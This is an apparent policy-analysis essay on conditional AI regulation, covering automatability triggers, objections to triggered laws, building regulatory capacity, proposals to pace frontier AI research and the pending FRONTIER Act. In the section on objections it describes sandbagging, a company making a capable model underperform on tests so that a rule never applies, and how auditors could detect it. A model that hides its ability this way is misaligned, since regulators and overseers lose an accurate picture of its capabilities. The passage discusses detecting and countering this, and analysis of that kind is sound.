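A rule can also start when the things it depends on are ready. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes *automatability triggers*, which put a rule into effect only when AI tools have pushed the cost of complying with it below a preset level. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI to run safety tests, write reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They generally disagree with each other about how much to regulate AI, and they offer the trigger as something both sides could accept.

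An advantage of this rule is that it would tend to start sooner when people need it sooner, because faster progress in AI both increases the danger and makes compliance cheaper. It would also help small companies, which find the fixed costs of regulation harder to bear.

But only some compliance costs will fall. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish the cost of paperwork from the cost of changing the product. They expect more of the total to remain than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who thinks AI will bring compliance costs close to zero. Suppose a rule costs a company $1 million a year, of which $700,000 is paperwork and $300,000 is engineering. If AI halves the paperwork cost every year and the engineering cost stays the same, the total falls to $475,000 after two years but never below $300,000. A trigger set at $400,000 would put the rule into effect in the third year, but one set at $250,000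 never would.

A more serious problem is that the trigger measures the cost of complying with a rule, not the danger the rule addresses. An AI model might be able to help make a weapon before AI tools can cheaply prove that it won't. Companies would also have little reason to build such tools, or to admit how cheap they had become, if doing so brought the rule into force. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest targeted support for developing the tools, which would help. So would a deadline for the rule to take effect, and a second trigger that starts the rule, whatever compliance costs, if tests show serious danger. The proposal suits broad rules that require a lot of documentation, such as Europe's duties for hiring software, better than rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

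### Two objections to conditional laws

Leicht thinks laws with triggers look better in theory than in practice. He was writing just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He welcomed the vote but didn't think anyone knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively.

He objects that the tests will be either vague or easy to manipulate. If an expert panel decides, companies cannot tell in advance when the rule will apply. If the rule depends on a specific test, a company can train its model for that test or, worse, make a capable model do badly on it so that the rule never applies (*sandbagging*). He finds no better signal. Chip purchases don't reveal the next kind of AI, because the same chips can be used for almost anything, and effects on jobs and economic growth may show up only after a sudden leap in ability.

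Auditors can overcome some sandbagging. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that they fine-tune a model on the relevant tasks, which should bring out an ability it has been hiding. It also suggests that they use AI to search the company's records for signs that the company trained the model to underperform. The safety margin can account for any sandbagging that remains. If a company could hide at most half of a model's ability, the trigger would need to be set at one sixteenth of the dangerous level instead of one eighth.

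Under King's proposal, a model would qualify by scoring high on any one of several demanding tests, which the Department of Commerce would choose and update. To keep a model from qualifying, a company would have to cheat on all of them. But using more tests also produces more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of qualifying on each of five independent tests, it has a 41% chance of qualifying on at least one.

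A vague trigger is more tolerable when the measure is temporary and the official who decides whether the trigger has been met has to give reasons. Companies would be unable to predict exactly when an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act might come, but they would know that it would expire. The Secretary must explain a final order in writing, and the company can demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary has to justify it. The company can then go to court.

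Leicht also objects that legislators want to show voters they have relieved a worry, which they can't do with a law that has no effect for years. But such laws exist. Since 1970, American law has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set rate. That is an easier case than AI, because the people who gain are voters and no company can falsify the unemployment rate. For AI, the best answer is probably to put the trigger in the same law as duties that start soon, such as reporting incidents, so that the law's sponsors have something to show voters.

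Recent events in Congress only partly bear him out. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill after the summer's incidents. Some politicians evidently saw credit in the subject. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the election. A Republican objection then blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Political interest was not enough to pass any AI safety law, with or without a trigger.

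### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate before they decide what to regulate. They argue that competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty will have no time left to build them. In effect, they want to shorten *m* in the formula above, which makes every kind of trigger work better.

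Their list includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, channels for governments to share information, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, testing before release, and better security for model weights. They say such measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies and that the costs would fall on taxpayers.

The public cost looks small. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. If the center would prevent a $10 billion loss, its budget would be justified at a hazard rate of at least 0.84% a year. If it would prevent only a tenth of that loss, the hazard rate would have to be at least 8.4% a year, so whether the spending is justified depends on how effective the testing is.

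The claim about companies is less convincing, because the list includes mandatory government tests. If a new model would earn its developer $200 million a month more than the old one, tests that delay its release by a month would cost that one company more than twice the center's yearly budget. The tests may cost almost nothing if officials run them alongside the company's own. Whistleblower protection is cheap, and the security standards that Winter and Bullock propose are voluntary.

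Capacity has other drawbacks that are harder to quantify. It needs funding every year, and the pandemic stockpiles show how easily that funding disappears once a scare is over. Officials can also misuse the capacity. The Institute for Progress, which recommends much of the same preparation, wants governments to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to abuse.

Winter and Bullock also overstate their case by arguing that if AI may transform the world soon, virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing. That argument would equally justify the strict precautionary rules they reject. The more modest argument that staff and information take a long time to acquire and are useful under many forecasts is enough to support most of their list. But even well-prepared officials have to decide when to act, so they also need a trigger.

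### Slowing down AI research

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published in late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were worried about AI that automates AI research. The statement left open what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress would make pacing an if-then rule, with a threshold for each kind of automated research that could be severely dangerous. If a company passed a threshold, incentives would move its computers and staff towards serving customers or making AI safer.

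The AI Futures Project worked out four options in about a week and calls them tentative:

| Option | Suggested rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | They can store up training data for later |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak |
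| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to recognise AI research |
| Limit on risk | For example, less than a 1% chance a month that a company causes an existential catastrophe | Depends on assessors, whom companies will try to influence |

The pause would be a stopgap until officials could run either of the next two schemes. The group recommends choosing only one of them, ideally the limit on risk, though that needs the most preparation.

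Outsiders find it hard to tell whether an experiment makes AI safer or merely more capable. Requiring companies to publish their safety research is a way around this problem, because a company that has to share the results with its rivals has little reason to use its safety research computers for secret improvements. But it will also keep its most valuable designs out of those experiments, which may make the safety research less relevant.

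The nine-month rule adapts to the speed of progress without anyone having to measure it. If ability doubles every six months, a nine-month-old model has about 35% of the newest model's ability. If it doubles every three months, the older model has 12.5%. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest, so people who expect slow progress have less reason to object to it.

Under a limit of 1% a month, three companies that each ran the maximum risk for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing the catastrophe. The AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high in one sense, and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. The 1% comes from the worked example that Gan's model also used, in which imaginary assessors put the risk at 75% at full speed and about 40% under such a limit. The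 group offers these numbers only as an illustration, because how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to make safe are highly uncertain.

The trigger for aggressive pacing would be roughly the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Group members' median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already help, but all favour piloting a moderate version now. They suggest that companies begin by devoting 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research.

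One of their reasons for not simply waiting is that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind. The margin formula also implies an earlier trigger. If it takes a year for people to agree and ability doubles every six months, the decision has to rest on a sign that appears at a quarter of the milestone's level.

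Bostrom feared that an early pause would make people refuse a later one. The AI Futures Project expects early pacing to set a precedent and teach officials how to do it. Neither view is backed by evidence from AI, but a small pilot would risk less credibility than a full pause and would show which view is more accurate.

Pacing in one country also has a time limit. The group estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A purely American slowdown could therefore provide about a year of extra time, while an international agreement might provide many years.

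### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering something much milder. Most of the FRONTIER Act consists of duties that grow with a developer's size, which officials would measure over the preceding three years:

| Developer | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
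| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Have a licensed verifier assess whether the framework is adequate |

The audit only checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier, which King says would report every six months, has to judge whether the framework is good enough. If the verifier finds that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, it must report this within seven days, and officials can demand an extra assessment after an incident. Unlike a fixed timetable, the last two provisions respond to evidence.

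King points out a gap in the financial tests. A company must meet both conditions to count as very large, so a research venture that had spent $15 billion and earned nothing would avoid the audit and the verifier, even if its model were the most dangerous in the world. He would require a company to meet only one of the conditions.

The bill's lead times are short. Officials would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, and large developers would have to comply a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after they first qualified if that was later. That leaves as little as six months between the deadline for the requirements and the start of compliance. Europe's first standard for high-risk systems was 18 months late, and a delay half as long would mean American companies had to comply before the requirements existed. Verifiers are another complement that barely exists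 yet. The bill would have GAO, the audit agency of Congress, report every year on whether there are enough of them, but the first report would not be due until a year after enactment.

Leicht's charge of vagueness could apply to the bill's safety standard. A risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a company that expects its AI to cure cancer could justify a great deal of risk. The bill leaves verifiers to decide how to measure whether a model meets the standard. That lets the tests change with the technology, but it makes the protection depend on the quality of the verifiers.

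The thresholds matter more because the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind on AI developers. If the federal trigger were set too high, California or New York could not add a lower one. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden more state law. It also covered subjects from workforce training to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. More than 200 state legislators objected to the draft, and the sponsors then narrowed it.

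Subramanyam had hoped that a committee would take up the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. A LegiScan record stored that month, *US HB9925* (2026), still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since July 23. Committees had approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).
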